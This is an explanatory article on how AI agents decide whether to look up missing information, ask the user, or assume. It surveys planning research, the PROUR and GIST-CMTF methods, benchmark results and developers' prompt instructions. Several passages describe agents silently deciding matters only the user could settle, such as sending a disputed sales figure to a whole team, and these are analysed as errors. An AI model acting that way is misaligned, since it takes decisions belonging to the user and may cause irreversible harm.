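# When AI agents should look for missing information before asking the user

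## The choice between looking, asking and assuming

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a file browser, a database or an email account, to carry out tasks. People instruct agents much as they instruct colleagues, and they leave things out. A request is underspecified if it omits something the agent needs to carry it out correctly. The agent can then look for the missing information with its tools, ask the user, or assume an answer.

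Whether an agent should look, ask or assume depends mostly on where the missing information is. Suppose a user writes, "update the report to match last month's format and send it to the team". This ordinary request leaves at least three things unspecified. The format is in last month's report, which the user has not attached. The team's addresses may be in the user's past messages. This month's draft also contains a sales figure that two colleagues dispute. The request doesn't say whether to include it, and that decision belongs to the user.

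### The loop, the harness and the ask tool

A language model on its own turns text into text. It "cannot open a file, run a command, or check whether it was right", according to Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop*. Engineers call the software that does these things for it the harness. *Agent Harness Design*, from Claude's developer Anthropic, lists four parts of a harness: the working loop, the tools, the management of what text the model sees, and the guardrails.

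*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop used by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a few facts about the machine, such as the current folder, and the user's message. If the model responds with a tool request, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the end of the prompt and gives the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model writes a message to the user, which ends the turn. The message often reports finished work, but it may also be a question.

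For the monthly report, the first tool call might list the files in the reports folder, the second might open last month's file, and the third might search the mailbox for the message it was sent in. Nothing in the loop forces the model to make any of these calls. On every pass it could instead write the new report from a general idea of what monthly reports look like, or stop and ask the user. So the agent has to choose between looking, asking and assuming repeatedly during a task, often over gaps that nobody could have seen at the start. For example, it may only discover the dispute over the sales figure while searching the mailbox for addresses.

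Looking for information also has drawbacks. Every tool output stays in the prompt, and a model can handle only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn and use up the window. Searches also take time, and reading a mailbox intrudes on privacy. But unlike a question, a search for last month's file doesn't take the user's attention.

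Many harnesses now include an ask tool, which the agent calls like any other tool to put a question to the user. Claude's version takes one to four questions per call, each with two to four answers to choose from. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, the harness pauses the work until the user replies, and the agent then continues with the answer. According to Google's *Ask User Tool*, the tool in the company's command-line agent also pauses until the user answers or closes the dialog.

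A pause to ask is harmless if the user is at the keyboard, but if the user has gone home, an unanswered question about page layout can hold up a report until morning. In OpenClaw, an agent that people can use through chat services such as Slack and Telegram, an ordinary question expires after fifteen minutes by default. The agent then goes on with its best judgment, according to OpenClaw's *Ask user*, so the unanswered question becomes an assumption. The same page describes a kind of question in Codex that stays open while the agent keeps working. Some agents cannot ask the user at all. Claude's subagents, helpers that take on part of a large task for the main agent, have no access to the ask tool. A subagent that is missing information has to look for it, make an assumption, or leave the matter to the main agent.

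Requests for permission differ from clarifying questions, though the two can look similar. An agent asks a clarifying question, such as "Should the disputed figure go in?", to get missing information from the user. It asks for permission, as in "May I send this email?", when it already has the details of an action and wants the user's consent. The two are harder to tell apart when the agent wants consent to look something up. In an example in Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, an agent is filing travel expenses when the system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent doesn't know the cap, but instead of asking the user what it is, it asks for permission to fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive.

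### Discoverable facts and user-held information

Here, the environment is everything the agent can reach with its tools: files, code, databases, documents and stored messages. Inspection means looking something up there without changing anything. A discoverable fact is missing information that inspection can supply. The term comes from OpenAI's instructions to Codex, where a typical example is the location of a particular data structure's definition in the code. User-held information is missing information that only the user has, such as an unstated preference or a decision not yet written down.

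"Without changing anything" has to allow for minor side effects. OpenAI's *plan prompt*, a January 2026 version of those instructions, lets Codex run tests and builds while it is still planning, even though these may leave temporary files behind, but forbids edits to the project's own files. Opening last month's report clearly counts as inspection, but sending a test email to see whether an old address still works does not, because somebody may receive it.

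For the three gaps in the report request, looking, asking and assuming give quite different results.

| Gap | Look | Ask | Assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last month's format | The exact layout, after opening one file | The same layout, described from memory, or a reply telling the agent to open the file | A generic layout that the user will probably send back |
| The team's addresses | Last month's recipients, if the message still exists and the list is current | A reliable list, though the user may have to look it up too | Guessed addresses, and a report in a stranger's inbox |
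| Whether to include the disputed figure | Both versions of the figure and the argument about them, but no decision | The decision | A decision that the user never made, already sent to the whole team |

The agent can look up the format, but only the user knows the decision about the figure. The agent can probably look up the addresses too, though they may be out of date.

These labels depend on the situation, so the same item can be labeled differently in another case. If the user wrote "leave the Q3 number out until finance confirms it" in a planning note yesterday, the decision is now a discoverable fact, and an agent that asks about it has overlooked the note. If the agent has no access to the mailbox and no other file lists the team, asking for the addresses is correct. An avoidable question is therefore a clarifying question that the agent could have answered by checking what it could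 reach and was allowed to read at the time. Nobody can tell from the wording alone whether a question was avoidable.

A silent assumption is a guess that the agent acts on without telling the user. The agent can also guess and tell the user what it assumed. OpenAI's *Collaboration Style* (2026), a set of instructions for a mode in which Codex works independently, tells the agent not to ask about missing information, but to make a sensible assumption and state it clearly in the final message. This works reasonably well for the layout of a report, because the user can read one line and correct the draft if the guess was wrong. It works much less well for the disputed sales figure, because the team has already read the number by the time the user learns that the agent chose the higher one.

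### Two opposite errors

An agent can go wrong by asking the user for information it could have found, or by deciding for itself something only the user could answer. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both errors with an airline's customer-service agent and a passenger who wants a later flight. In the first version, the agent learns what the passenger prefers but then asks for a ticket number that its own tools could have retrieved, and the task stalls. In the second, it looks up the reservation and the available flights but doesn't ask what the passenger means by "later", and books the wrong flight. In the successful version, it asks about the preference and looks up the rest. The paper then formalizes the distinction as two kinds of uncertainty about the agent's next action.

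In the report example, the first error is to ask the user "What format did last month's report use?" The user notices it immediately, finds it irritating, and loses perhaps a minute. The second error is harder to catch because it looks like diligence. Suppose the agent searches the mailbox, finds a message in which someone from finance writes that the figure had better stay out, and leaves it out. The person from finance is only one party to the dispute, and the user may well have sided with the other. A user who checks the work will find that the agent cited this message instead of getting the user's decision. The citation makes the choice more reassuring than a bare guess, but no more correct.

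Fixing one of these errors tends to make the other worse. Anthropic points out that an agent that stops at every possible question gives up most of the autonomy that makes it useful, while one that always pushes through risks misreading what the user intended. A general instruction to ask more, or to ask less, changes how often the agent asks, but it doesn't help with the skill the agent needs, which is telling the report's layout from the disputed figure.

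Needless questions and wrong guesses also differ in how easily they can be repaired. A needless question is over once the user answers it. A wrong guess about layout can be fixed in another draft, but an email sent to the wrong people, or with the wrong number in it, can't be taken back. So there is a reasonable case for asking more readily just before a step that can't be undone, and for guessing more freely about things the user will see and can change.

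### When the evidence is there but doesn't settle the matter

Some vague requests have a definite answer in the environment. One task in *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a collection of test tasks for agents, is to update candidates' details in a personnel database from a set of résumés. The instruction doesn't say how to format the entries, but the database already holds some examples, which the agent should look at and follow. The designers wrote their instructions so that the environment would always determine what the user meant. Real offices and codebases don't guarantee this, and much of the difficulty comes from evidence that is outdated, conflicting or only suggestive.

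Evidence can go stale. The list of people who received last month's report was right when the user sent the message, but since then one person has moved to another department and a new colleague has started, and the old message shows neither change. Evidence can just as easily conflict. The folder may hold two files that could both be last month's report, one marked "final" and the other modified two days later.

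Suggestive evidence causes the most trouble because it hints at what the user wants without stating it. If the last three reports all left out disputed figures, that could be the user's policy, an accident, or a habit of whoever wrote them. Similarly, if every existing part of a program handles errors in one way, an agent adding a new part has good grounds to do the same. But the user may dislike the old way and may have wanted the new part precisely to get away from it. An agent can find out by looking that a convention exists, but not whether the user wants it continued.

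OpenAI's *Improve plan mode prompt*, another version of the Codex instructions, has a workable rule for such cases. The agent searches the likely places first. It asks only if several candidates remain plausible, if it has found nothing and still needs a name or some context, or if the ambiguity is about what the user intends. When it asks, it offers the candidates it found and recommends one. For the report, it might ask, "Last month's report went to seven people, and one of them has since left the team. Should I send it to the other six?" The agent still has to ask, but because it looked first, the user can answer with one word. "Who is on the team?" would take the user more effort and might produce a worse list, since people forget names.

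The rule doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be before a search counts as having found the answer. Three reports without disputed figures may be too few, but thirty and a note in the style guide would satisfy most people. The point between them at which asking becomes unnecessary depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

### Benchmarks, simulated users and training by reward

Researchers usually compare agents on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. The Tool Decathlon has 108 tasks, each with an instruction and a script that checks the result. About two-thirds also start from a prepared state, such as a folder of mixed files or a course website with dozens of students. The report task would, in this format, consist of the request, a folder with last month's file, a mailbox containing emails, and a script that checks the layout and the recipients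 of the final email.

The case of the disputed figure is harder to test because someone has to answer the agent's questions. Using a person for every test run would be slow and expensive, so many researchers use a user simulator, a language model that plays the user. It receives a description of what the user wants, which the agent can't see, and answers the agent's questions based on it. In their airline and retail tasks, Li and colleagues use a strict simulator that gives details only in reply to precise and relevant questions. A simulator is good for testing whether the agent asked for the right thing, but it is a poor guide to how much the questions would burden a real user, who may be busy or lose patience.

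In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This avoids having to write out the correct behaviour step by step, but someone still has to decide what earns the score, and that decision strongly affects whether the model asks clarifying questions. If finished tasks are rewarded and questions carry no penalty, nothing discourages the model from asking the user about last month's format. A heavy penalty on every question makes the model more likely to guess the disputed figure.

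## Theory: does the answer lie with the user or in the environment?

An agent that notices a gap in a request must work out whether the user or the environment can fill it. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that studies how programs choose sequences of actions, worked on this problem long before language models. They started from the idea that finding something out is an action an agent can plan like any other.

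### Finding out as an action

Moore (1980), in *Reasoning About Knowledge and Action*, explains the idea with a locked safe. Almost anyone can physically dial the right combination, but a person who doesn't know it can't open the safe that way. A person who has the combination on a piece of paper can open the safe by reading the paper and then dialing. Most planning programs of the time couldn't represent this difference because they assumed complete knowledge of the situation. An agent without complete knowledge has to check whether it has the information a plan needs and, if it doesn't, work out how to get the rest.

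Sometimes an agent has to infer the answer from what it finds. In Moore's example, an agent uses litmus paper to test whether a solution is acid. To learn the answer, the agent must know that the test took place, what color the paper turned, and how the color depends on acidity. In the same way, an agent has to infer this month's recipients from last month's email.

*A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes a softbot, or software robot, that used planning to carry out vague requests through Unix commands and the early web. One request was to send the budget memos to "Mitchell at CMU" (Carnegie Mellon University). Asking for Mitchell's full name would be a pointless annoyance if only one Mitchell worked there, so the softbot first ran a directory command that listed every Mitchell at the university. It asked the user to choose only if the list had more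 than one.

The softbot sometimes asked the user before searching. If the user left out the university, it would have had to search the whole internet for Mitchells. It therefore estimated the effort of a search before starting, and if that was high, it asked for Mitchell's workplace, city or field of interest. Etzioni and Weld describe this as balancing the effort of searching against the nuisance of pestering the user, though they don't quantify the nuisance.

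An agent that looks for information also needs to know when to stop. The planner in *Omnipotence Without Omniscience* (Golden, Etzioni and Weld, 1994) kept observations separate from changes to the world and recorded where its information was complete. Once it had listed every file in a folder, it could conclude that a file missing from the list wasn't there. Without such a record, an agent looking for an Alaska Airlines fare under $80 might check with the airline, find nothing, and then search one travel agency after another for the same flights. Searching a mailbox rarely gives this kind of certainty, since the relevant message may use different words from the query.

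### Questions with preconditions and effects

The softbot fell back on asking the user when searching took too many resources. *GIST-CMTF* (Babu and Shukla, 2026) instead treats questions and tools alike. Each tool has a short contract that lists the preconditions that must hold before the agent uses it and the effects that hold afterwards. Clarifying questions have contracts too. For example, a question might have the precondition "ambiguous goal" and the effect "goal specified", or the precondition "missing entity" and the effect "entity identified".

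A filter uses these contracts to find a route from the current situation to the goal, and it shows the model only the next tool on that route. This works badly if the system has the wrong goal. "Take care of this email" could mean summarize it, draft a reply, send a reply or archive it, and each goal has a valid route. GIST-CMTF therefore has a model list the candidate goals with a confidence score for each. In the simplest version, the agent asks the user when the top score is below a threshold or too close to the second. The agent can also check for missing details, vague verbs such as "handle", and actions that others will see, such as sending or deleting.

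Babu and Shukla ran seven models on 120 tasks with simulated tools. GIST-CMTF completed 97.0% of the runs, against 80.1% for a version that always pursued the top-scoring goal. Runs that ended in a goal the user hadn't intended fell from 19.4% to 2.5%. But GIST-CMTF also asked a needless question in 16.8% of the runs where the request was clear.

These gains come partly from fixing a problem that the filter creates. When the models were given all 32 tools and no filter chose a goal for them, no run ended in a wrong goal, although many failed in other ways. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 97.5% of tasks without the filter and 100% with GIST-CMTF, while Amazon's much weaker Nova 2 Lite went from 25.8% to 89.2%. The method seems to matter mostly for models that handle a large set of tools badly.

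GIST-CMTF also keeps an agent from looking for missing information before it asks. It tests for ambiguity before it compares any tools, and as long as the request counts as ambiguous, asking the user is the only action available. If the user doesn't name the recipient of a file, the agent can't first check the mailbox for a likely one. The notation doesn't require this restriction. A mailbox search could have the effect "entity identified" just as a question does, and the system could then pick whichever takes less effort.

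### Splitting the uncertainty in two

Li and colleagues' paper on airline and retail agents proposes PROUR, a method that addresses whether the missing information lies with the user or in the environment. At each step, PROUR estimates how unsure the agent is about its next action, then how much of that uncertainty comes from not knowing what the user wants.

A model first reads the conversation and writes one plausible interpretation of the user's goal. It does this five times independently. For each interpretation, the model then proposes four possible next actions, which can be tool calls or replies to the user. PROUR pools all the valid proposals and has the model score each pooled action under every interpretation. This gives one probability distribution over next actions for each interpretation.

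The measure of uncertainty is entropy. For a distribution p over actions a, it is

H(p) = −Σ p(a) log p(a)

Entropy is zero if one action has all the probability, and it is highest if all actions are equally likely. Write p₁ to p_K for the distributions under the K readings, and p̄ for their average. PROUR then computes two quantities:

EU = (1/K) Σ H(p_k)

AU = H(p̄) − EU

EU is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once the agent settles on a reading. AU is the extra uncertainty that comes from disagreement between readings. It equals the average divergence of the separate distributions from p̄, so it is never negative and is zero when all readings lead to the same prediction. Rearranging the second formula gives H(p̄) = AU + EU, so the two parts account for all of the agent's estimated uncertainty about what to do next.

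The letters stand for aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. In statistics, aleatoric uncertainty usually comes from chance and epistemic uncertainty from lack of knowledge. PROUR uses AU as a sign that the user has the missing information and EU as a sign that the environment has it. The routing rule, with the thresholds that Li and colleagues chose for their main model, is:

- If AU is above 0.25, ask the user.
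- If AU is 0.25 or less and EU is above 0.20, check the environment.
- Otherwise, act.

For example, suppose a passenger asks for a later flight. The agent can interpret the request in two ways, and it can book either tonight's flight or tomorrow morning's. The table gives the probabilities of the two bookings in that order, and the entropies use natural logarithms.

| Situation | First reading | Second reading | AU | EU | Next step |
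|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The readings are "later today" and "tomorrow", and the agent knows both flights have seats | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.69 | 0 | Ask |
| Both readings amount to "the next flight with a free seat", and the agent hasn't checked the seats | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.69 | Look |
| The readings are "later today" and "tomorrow", and either flight might be full | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.37 | 0.33 | Ask first |

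In all three rows the average distribution is (0.5, 0.5), with an entropy of 0.69. A single measure of confidence would therefore be the same in all three cases, although the agent needs to ask the passenger in one and check the seat map in another. In the third row, if the passenger answers "today", both readings give (0.9, 0.1). AU drops to zero but EU is still 0.33, so the agent then checks the seats.

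The thresholds are fairly strict. If four of five readings point firmly to one action and the fifth points firmly to another, AU is 0.50, twice the threshold for asking a question. With two candidate actions, an EU of 0.20 corresponds to a split of about 95 to 5, so the agent checks the environment unless it is nearly certain.

A separate model with read-only tools does the checking. It must cite a tool result, a calculation or a passage of company policy, or else reply that it has insufficient evidence. Lookups also happen outside this checking mode. For example, if every interpretation calls for opening the passenger's reservation next, AU and EU are both near zero, and opening the reservation counts as acting.

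### What the two numbers leave out

*Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, rejects the split between aleatoric uncertainty (AU) and epistemic uncertainty (EU) for conversations with users, where the task itself may be unclear at the start. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, summarizes the objection with the example of a chatbot deciding whether to ask a follow-up question. Its uncertainty is aleatoric if nothing available at that moment can reduce it, and epistemic if a question could, so the label depends on how the modeler draws the boundary. Li and colleagues avoid most of this dispute by using AU and EU only as practical labels for where to look. Their approach depends on whether high AU identifies the gaps that the user has to fill.

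AU can miss an ambiguity because it detects only those that appear in the readings the model samples. If all five readings take "later" to mean later the same day, they agree on the next action, AU is zero, and the agent books tonight's flight for a passenger who meant next week. EU has a similar weakness. It shows that the agent doesn't know what to do under a given reading, but this isn't evidence that any file or database contains the answer.

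Neither number reflects the stakes. Two readings that differ on which folder to file an email in can produce the same AU as two that differ on whether to delete it. *Value of Information* (2026) proposes a rule that includes the stakes by comparing how much an answer would improve the agent's final action with the burden of the question on the user. Such a rule needs estimates of both, which PROUR's thresholds don't require.

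PROUR also takes a lot of computation. One routing decision takes about 30 calls to the model, and the scoring step needs the probabilities that the model assigns to each piece of text, which Matsnev notes most commercial interfaces don't expose. Matsnev's method takes a single call. Along with its next action, the agent writes down its confidence in that action and its uncertainty about whether the request is complete. It asks the user when this uncertainty passes a threshold. The method was tested in a simulated household where half the tasks had missing details. Compared with using a single confidence number, it improved a combined score for asking when needed and not asking otherwise by an average of 73% across five models. But the method decides only whether to ask, so it doesn't help an agent choose between the user and a database. It also relies on models rating themselves, and they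 tend to be overconfident when they do.

### Why PROUR settles the goal first

When AU and EU are both high, PROUR asks the user before it checks anything. Li and colleagues chose this order because the right thing to look up may depend on what the user wants. If the agent doesn't know whether the passenger means today or tomorrow, it doesn't know which day's seats to check, and looking first could turn up information the user doesn't need. Misreading the goal can also spoil every later step, as in GIST-CMTF's valid routes to unintended goals.

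This is the reverse of the softbot's order and of some developers' instructions, which tell agents to explore before asking anything. The conflict is smaller than it appears because AU measures disagreement about the next action, not about the whole goal. For the memos to Mitchell, the next action is the same directory search whichever Mitchell the user means, so AU is close to zero and the agent searches without asking.

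A real conflict remains where the readings call for different next steps and a quick search would have made the question unnecessary. In the third row of the table, for example, tonight's flight may be full. An agent that checked both flights first would then find only one available and could offer it, whereas an agent following PROUR would ask the passenger to choose between the two. Looking first is clearly better when there are only two flights to check, but asking first is better when there are ten readings that each require an hour of searching. A fixed order can't be right for both cases, and PROUR's rule doesn't account for how much effort a search takes.

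Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, work out what the order should be if the agent knows the costs. In their model, the missing detail is somewhere in the records with probability p. If it is there, each search finds it with probability α. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k)

Each failed search makes it more likely that the detail isn't in the records, so the chance that the next search succeeds falls. With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, that chance starts at 30%, drops to 21% after one failure and 14% after two, and is about 2% after five.

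Their worked example sets a penalty of 0.1 for each search and 1 for each period of delay and each answer from the user, who is available half the time. When the agent should ask depends on the penalty for the interruption itself. The agent should ask at once if that penalty is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it is 3, after three if it is 8, and after six if it is 60.

An agent can keep searching after it asks the user. In this example, it should keep looking while the user is away until five searches have failed, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. An agent with other useful work may have reason to ask earlier, because it can do that work while it waits. PROUR doesn't have this option because it chooses one mode at each step.

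Wang and colleagues assume that the agent knows p and α and that every answer and every successful search is correct. Real agents have at best a rough idea of p, and their searches can return stale or conflicting records. Still, the result undermines any universal rule about whether to search or ask first. PROUR's order makes most sense where the user's goal determines which search to run, or where searches take a lot of resources.

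### Where the missing information was

Li and colleagues support their case for routing with a count of 19,022 steps from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of a shop and an airline. GPT-5.5 labeled the steps, and the researchers checked and corrected the labels. In 89.1% of the steps, the agent lacked the kind of information that profiles, tools, company policy, calculation or the earlier conversation could supply. The other 10.9% concerned the user's intentions or preferences.

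The largest groups in the 89.1% are close to discoverable facts in the ordinary sense. They include 6,438 steps to identify a customer, order or reservation, and 3,880 to look up the current state of something. But 5,388 steps, more than a quarter of the total, are checks on the agent's own work, such as whether it added up a price correctly or finished canceling the old booking. Nobody would ask a customer about these, and leaving them out raises the user's share to about 15%.

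The count also includes 645 avoidable questions, nearly one for every three steps that did need the customer's intent or preference.

Li and colleagues chose the thresholds using a second set of labels, which oddly classes email addresses, zip codes and order numbers as facts to look up, even when the agent needs the customer to state them. A customer who contacts a shop without giving a name or an order number may be the only available source for both. That is user-held information by the definitions used here, but the labels favor checking the environment.

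### Training the questions

An agent that has chosen a source still needs to word its question well. In PROUR, a small model called the query generator writes either a question for the user or a query for the checking model. It is the only part of the system that Li and colleagues trained, and they used reinforcement learning.

The reward measures how much an exchange helps to identify the right answer. Let h be the conversation so far, m the mode (asking or checking), Q the query, A the reply and Y the target. Then

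R = ℓ(Y | h, m, Q, A) − ℓ(Y | h, m)

where ℓ is the average log-probability that the generator assigns to each token, or word fragment, of the target. When the agent asks the user, the target is a written statement of the user's true goal. When it checks the environment, the target is the next tool call in the benchmark's reference solution. A query that makes the target more likely earns a positive reward, and staying silent earns zero. The average reward rose from near zero to about 0.7 during training. At that level, an exchange makes each token of the target about twice as likely.

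The reward comes from *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which studied an agent that could ask only the user. With the full reward, the agent's success rate rose from 15.4% to 17.8%. Without the subtraction, when the reward was only the probability after the exchange, the success rate fell to 12.8%. A plausible explanation is that the simpler reward gives credit even when the model could already guess the goal and the question didn't help.

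Both teams trained with a strict user simulator. If the simulated user revealed the whole goal in reply to "Anything else?", the generator would learn to ask that every time.

### Results and their limits

Li and colleagues trained the generator on retail conversations and tested the whole system on 115 other retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. They also tested a version that could only ask, one that could only check, and one in which a prompted model chose the mode without computing AU and EU.

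| Version | Retail success | Airline success | Average success | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base agent | 16.80% | 18.00% | 17.40% | 28.90 |
| Asking only | 24.30% | 26.00% | 25.15% | 23.20 |
| Checking only | 15.70% | 30.00% | 22.85% | 30.70 |
| Prompted choice of mode | 23.50% | 28.00% | 25.75% | 23.39 |
| PROUR | 27.00% | 29.33% | 28.17% | 21.33 |

PROUR has the best average and needs the fewest steps. But most of its improvement over the base agent doesn't depend on routing. Asking alone accounts for nearly 8 of the almost 11 points, and the full system adds 3 more. Checking alone does slightly worse than the base agent on retail tasks but scores higher than PROUR on airline tasks. That lead is only 0.67 points, which is a single run out of 150 (50 airline tasks with three runs each).

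It's odd that asking helps so much if only 10.9% of the gaps lie with the user. This may be because misunderstanding the goal usually ruins the task, while an agent has several chances to find a missing fact as it works. That would support PROUR's order, but the experiment doesn't isolate the order's effect, since Li and colleagues report no version that checks the environment first when both numbers are high.

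The computed split seems to be more accurate than prompting. On 240 labeled airline steps, PROUR's accuracy, averaged over the three modes, was 74%, against 54% for the prompted model. But the thresholds don't carry over well between models. For another model, GLM-4-32B, the best values were 0.20 and 0.08, and switching to them raised average success from 33.26% to 37.00%.

The gains persist with stronger agents. Average success rose from 25.19% to 40.25% with Qwen3-32B, which has four times as many parameters as the main agent, and from 37.12% to 48.20% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Little of this gain came from training the query generator, since an untrained 8-billion-parameter generator already reached 38.65% and 46.90% with the same two agents.

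Without retraining, PROUR averaged 29.00% on τ³-bench, a later benchmark that adds telecom customers, compared with 16.98% for the base agent. The airline tasks were again an exception, as the prompted choice of mode beat PROUR by 36% to 30%. This result is harder to attribute to chance than the one on τ-bench, which came from a single run.

The step count leaves out the 30 or so model calls behind each routing decision, so fewer steps don't mean less computing. When Li and colleagues capped these decisions at 16 per task, the average success rate rose slightly to 29.42% and the time per task fell from 697 to 559 seconds. Further checking seems to add clutter once the main uncertainties are gone.

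All of this evidence comes from agents that fail at least half of their tasks. The main agent and most of the supporting parts used Qwen3-8B, a small model by current standards, and the trained generator had only 1.7 billion parameters. Li and colleagues didn't test a frontier model, which may do much of the routing without help.

The setting also makes looking for information more useful than in most other work. A customer-service agent has a complete database of orders and flights, a written policy for nearly every case, and customers who want one of a few standard things. An agent that drafts a speech or designs a website has far less to look up, and more of what it's missing depends on the user's taste, purpose or decisions the user hasn't made yet. The 89.1% figure comes from airline and retail customer service, and the share is probably lower in open-ended work.

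## Developers' instructions: what agents are told to do

Companies that build agents instruct them in plain language when to look for information and when to ask the user. These instructions appear in system prompts, which developers put in front of every conversation, and in prompting guides, which offer passages that other developers can copy into their own prompts. Most of the recent instructions have the agent look before it asks, even in cases where PROUR would ask first.

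These documents are good evidence of what a developer wants but weak evidence of what a model does, because developers often add a line when the model misbehaves without it. When Anthropic dropped a ban on the word "honestly" from Claude's prompt in April 2026, Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, presumed that the new model had lost the habit of using it. The ban was back by September. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, calls it a hot fix for a habit that was hard to train out or that somebody reported too late. A rule against needless questions may likewise mean that the model was asking too many.

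Anthropic publishes the prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps, but not the one for Claude Code, its coding agent. Even the published prompts leave out blocks that Anthropic adds for features such as web search (Willison, *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, 2026). OpenAI, by contrast, keeps the instructions for its Codex agent in a public code repository, so outsiders can follow each revision.

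### GPT-5: keep working and don't ask

OpenAI's August 2025 prompting guide for GPT-5 includes a passage on persistence for developers who want a more independent agent. The passage instructs the agent, when unsure, to research or deduce the most reasonable approach and continue without asking the user to confirm or clarify its assumptions, because it can always adjust later. The agent should document those assumptions when it finishes.

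With this instruction, the agent in the report example would send one of the disputed sales figures to the whole team and mention its choice afterwards. The guide's remedy is to set a different threshold for asking for each tool. OpenAI suggests that an agent ask readily before using a payment tool and hardly ever before running a search.

The same guide has passages that limit how long the agent searches. In one, the agent stops once it can name exactly what to change, or once about 70% of the top results point to the same place. A stricter version allows at most two tool calls and accepts that the answer may not be fully correct. To look further, the agent must first give the user its findings and open questions. Developers were meant to choose among these passages based on how much independence and speed they wanted. The strict limit could easily produce avoidable questions, because an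 agent that needs three searches to find a fact must go to the user after two.

### Codex's plan mode, step by step

OpenAI recommends Codex's plan mode for tasks that are complex, ambiguous or hard to describe. When the user switches it on, Codex investigates and asks questions but doesn't edit the project. Its final plan must be "decision complete", meaning another engineer or agent could carry it out without making any decisions. Codex therefore has to fill every gap it notices with a fact, an answer from the user or a stated assumption.

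OpenAI's *plan prompt (#9975)* divides the work into three phases:

1. Codex studies the environment. It reads files, settings and documentation, and resolves everything it can by inspection. If an action is closer to "doing the work" than to planning it, Codex leaves it alone.
2. Codex asks what the user wants, including the goal, the audience, the limits of the task and the main preferences. If an ambiguity with a large effect remains, it has to ask before it plans. Each round of questions includes one that checks its understanding so far.
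3. Codex settles how to build the thing, including how data moves through it, what could fail and how to test it.

In all three phases, Codex treats discoverable facts differently from preferences and trade-offs. For facts, it searches first and asks the user only if the search doesn't settle the matter.

Codex should ask about preferences early, because it can't find them by searching. It offers two to four mutually exclusive options and marks one as the recommended default. If the user doesn't answer, Codex uses the default and records it in the plan as an assumption.

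Suppose a user asks Codex to limit how many requests each customer can send to a web service. Codex can search for the code that receives the requests. If it finds two programs that receive them, it may name both and ask which one the user means. Codex also asks whether to reject the extra requests or queue them, because that is a trade-off, and it recommends an option, such as rejecting them. If the user doesn't answer, Codex lists rejection as an assumption in its plan. The user can still change it, because Codex hasn't edited anything yet.

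The line between facts and preferences is less clear than this suggests. OpenAI gives "which UI component should we use?" as an example of a question not to ask if exploring the code can make the answer clear. The code can only show which button or menu the other screens use, so OpenAI is in effect telling agents to follow the existing convention on a matter of taste.

Other coding agents have similar modes. The instructions in *plan mode active*, from a third-party agent, use almost the same words to forbid questions that the agent could answer by exploring. Google's *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* is more permissive. It gives the location of a hidden configuration file as an example of something the agent might ask for, whereas Codex would have to search for the file first. Google also lets its agent read GitHub issues, database schemas and Google Docs while planning, so the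 agent can find more answers without asking the user.

### How OpenAI changed the wording

OpenAI revised the plan-mode prompt several times in early 2026. OpenAI's *Plan prompt (#9877)* replaced a version that was more than 200 lines long and had the most detailed rules on searching. Under that version, Codex had to run at least two targeted searches before asking about a fact, one for the exact term and one for a likely variant. If it found a single best match, it had to proceed without asking and record the match as an assumption. When it found several candidates, it could ask only if a wrong choice would materially change the implementation.

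The replacement, about 40 lines long, kept the two searches but dropped the instruction about a single best match and the condition about a wrong choice. Every question still had to change the plan, confirm an assumption or settle a real trade-off. OpenAI now encouraged Codex to "ask a lot, but never ask trivia", in batches of four to ten questions.

By the time of OpenAI's *Improve plan mode prompt (#9968)*, OpenAI had dropped the required number of searches. Codex still had to run "targeted searches", and OpenAI had banned questions that the environment could answer. These versions of the prompt still began with a conversation about the user's intent. Soon afterwards, OpenAI added an exploration phase before that conversation. #9975 gave this phase the heading "explore first, ask second" and removed the advice to ask questions in batches of four to ten.

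Baumann's *plan mode*, a further revision from OpenAI, requires Codex to make at least one targeted search or inspection before it asks the user any question, unless it has no files or code to look at. The stated aim was to encourage Codex to explore first. The only testing Baumann reports is a manual check that the new version did so.

This minimum applies to preferences as well as facts, so Codex has to look at something before asking even about taste. One search takes little time and helps Codex offer options that fit the existing code, but it can be perfunctory. OpenAI separately tells Codex to exhaust "reasonable" exploration before asking, and leaves it to judge what is reasonable.

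OpenAI went from two searches to no fixed number, and then to one search. In the model by Wang and colleagues, the right number depends on how likely the answer is to be in the files and how much an interruption matters, which may explain why it is hard to settle on a fixed number. A fixed minimum may still be useful for an agent that otherwise asks before looking at all.

### Claude: try a tool before asking

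Anthropic gave Claude a comparable rule for ordinary chat on April 16, 2026, when it released Claude Opus 4.7. The system prompt, published in English in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), had a new section called "acting_vs_clarifying", which combines two rules:

- If a request leaves out minor details, Claude should make a reasonable attempt. It asks at the start only if it can't answer without the missing information, for example because the user mentions an attachment that isn't there.
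- If a tool could resolve the ambiguity or supply the missing information, Claude should try the tool before asking. Anthropic's examples include running a search, looking up the user's location and checking a calendar.

Anthropic says it would rather Claude search for missing information than ask the person "to do the lookup themselves". Claude also has to search again if the first results are irrelevant.

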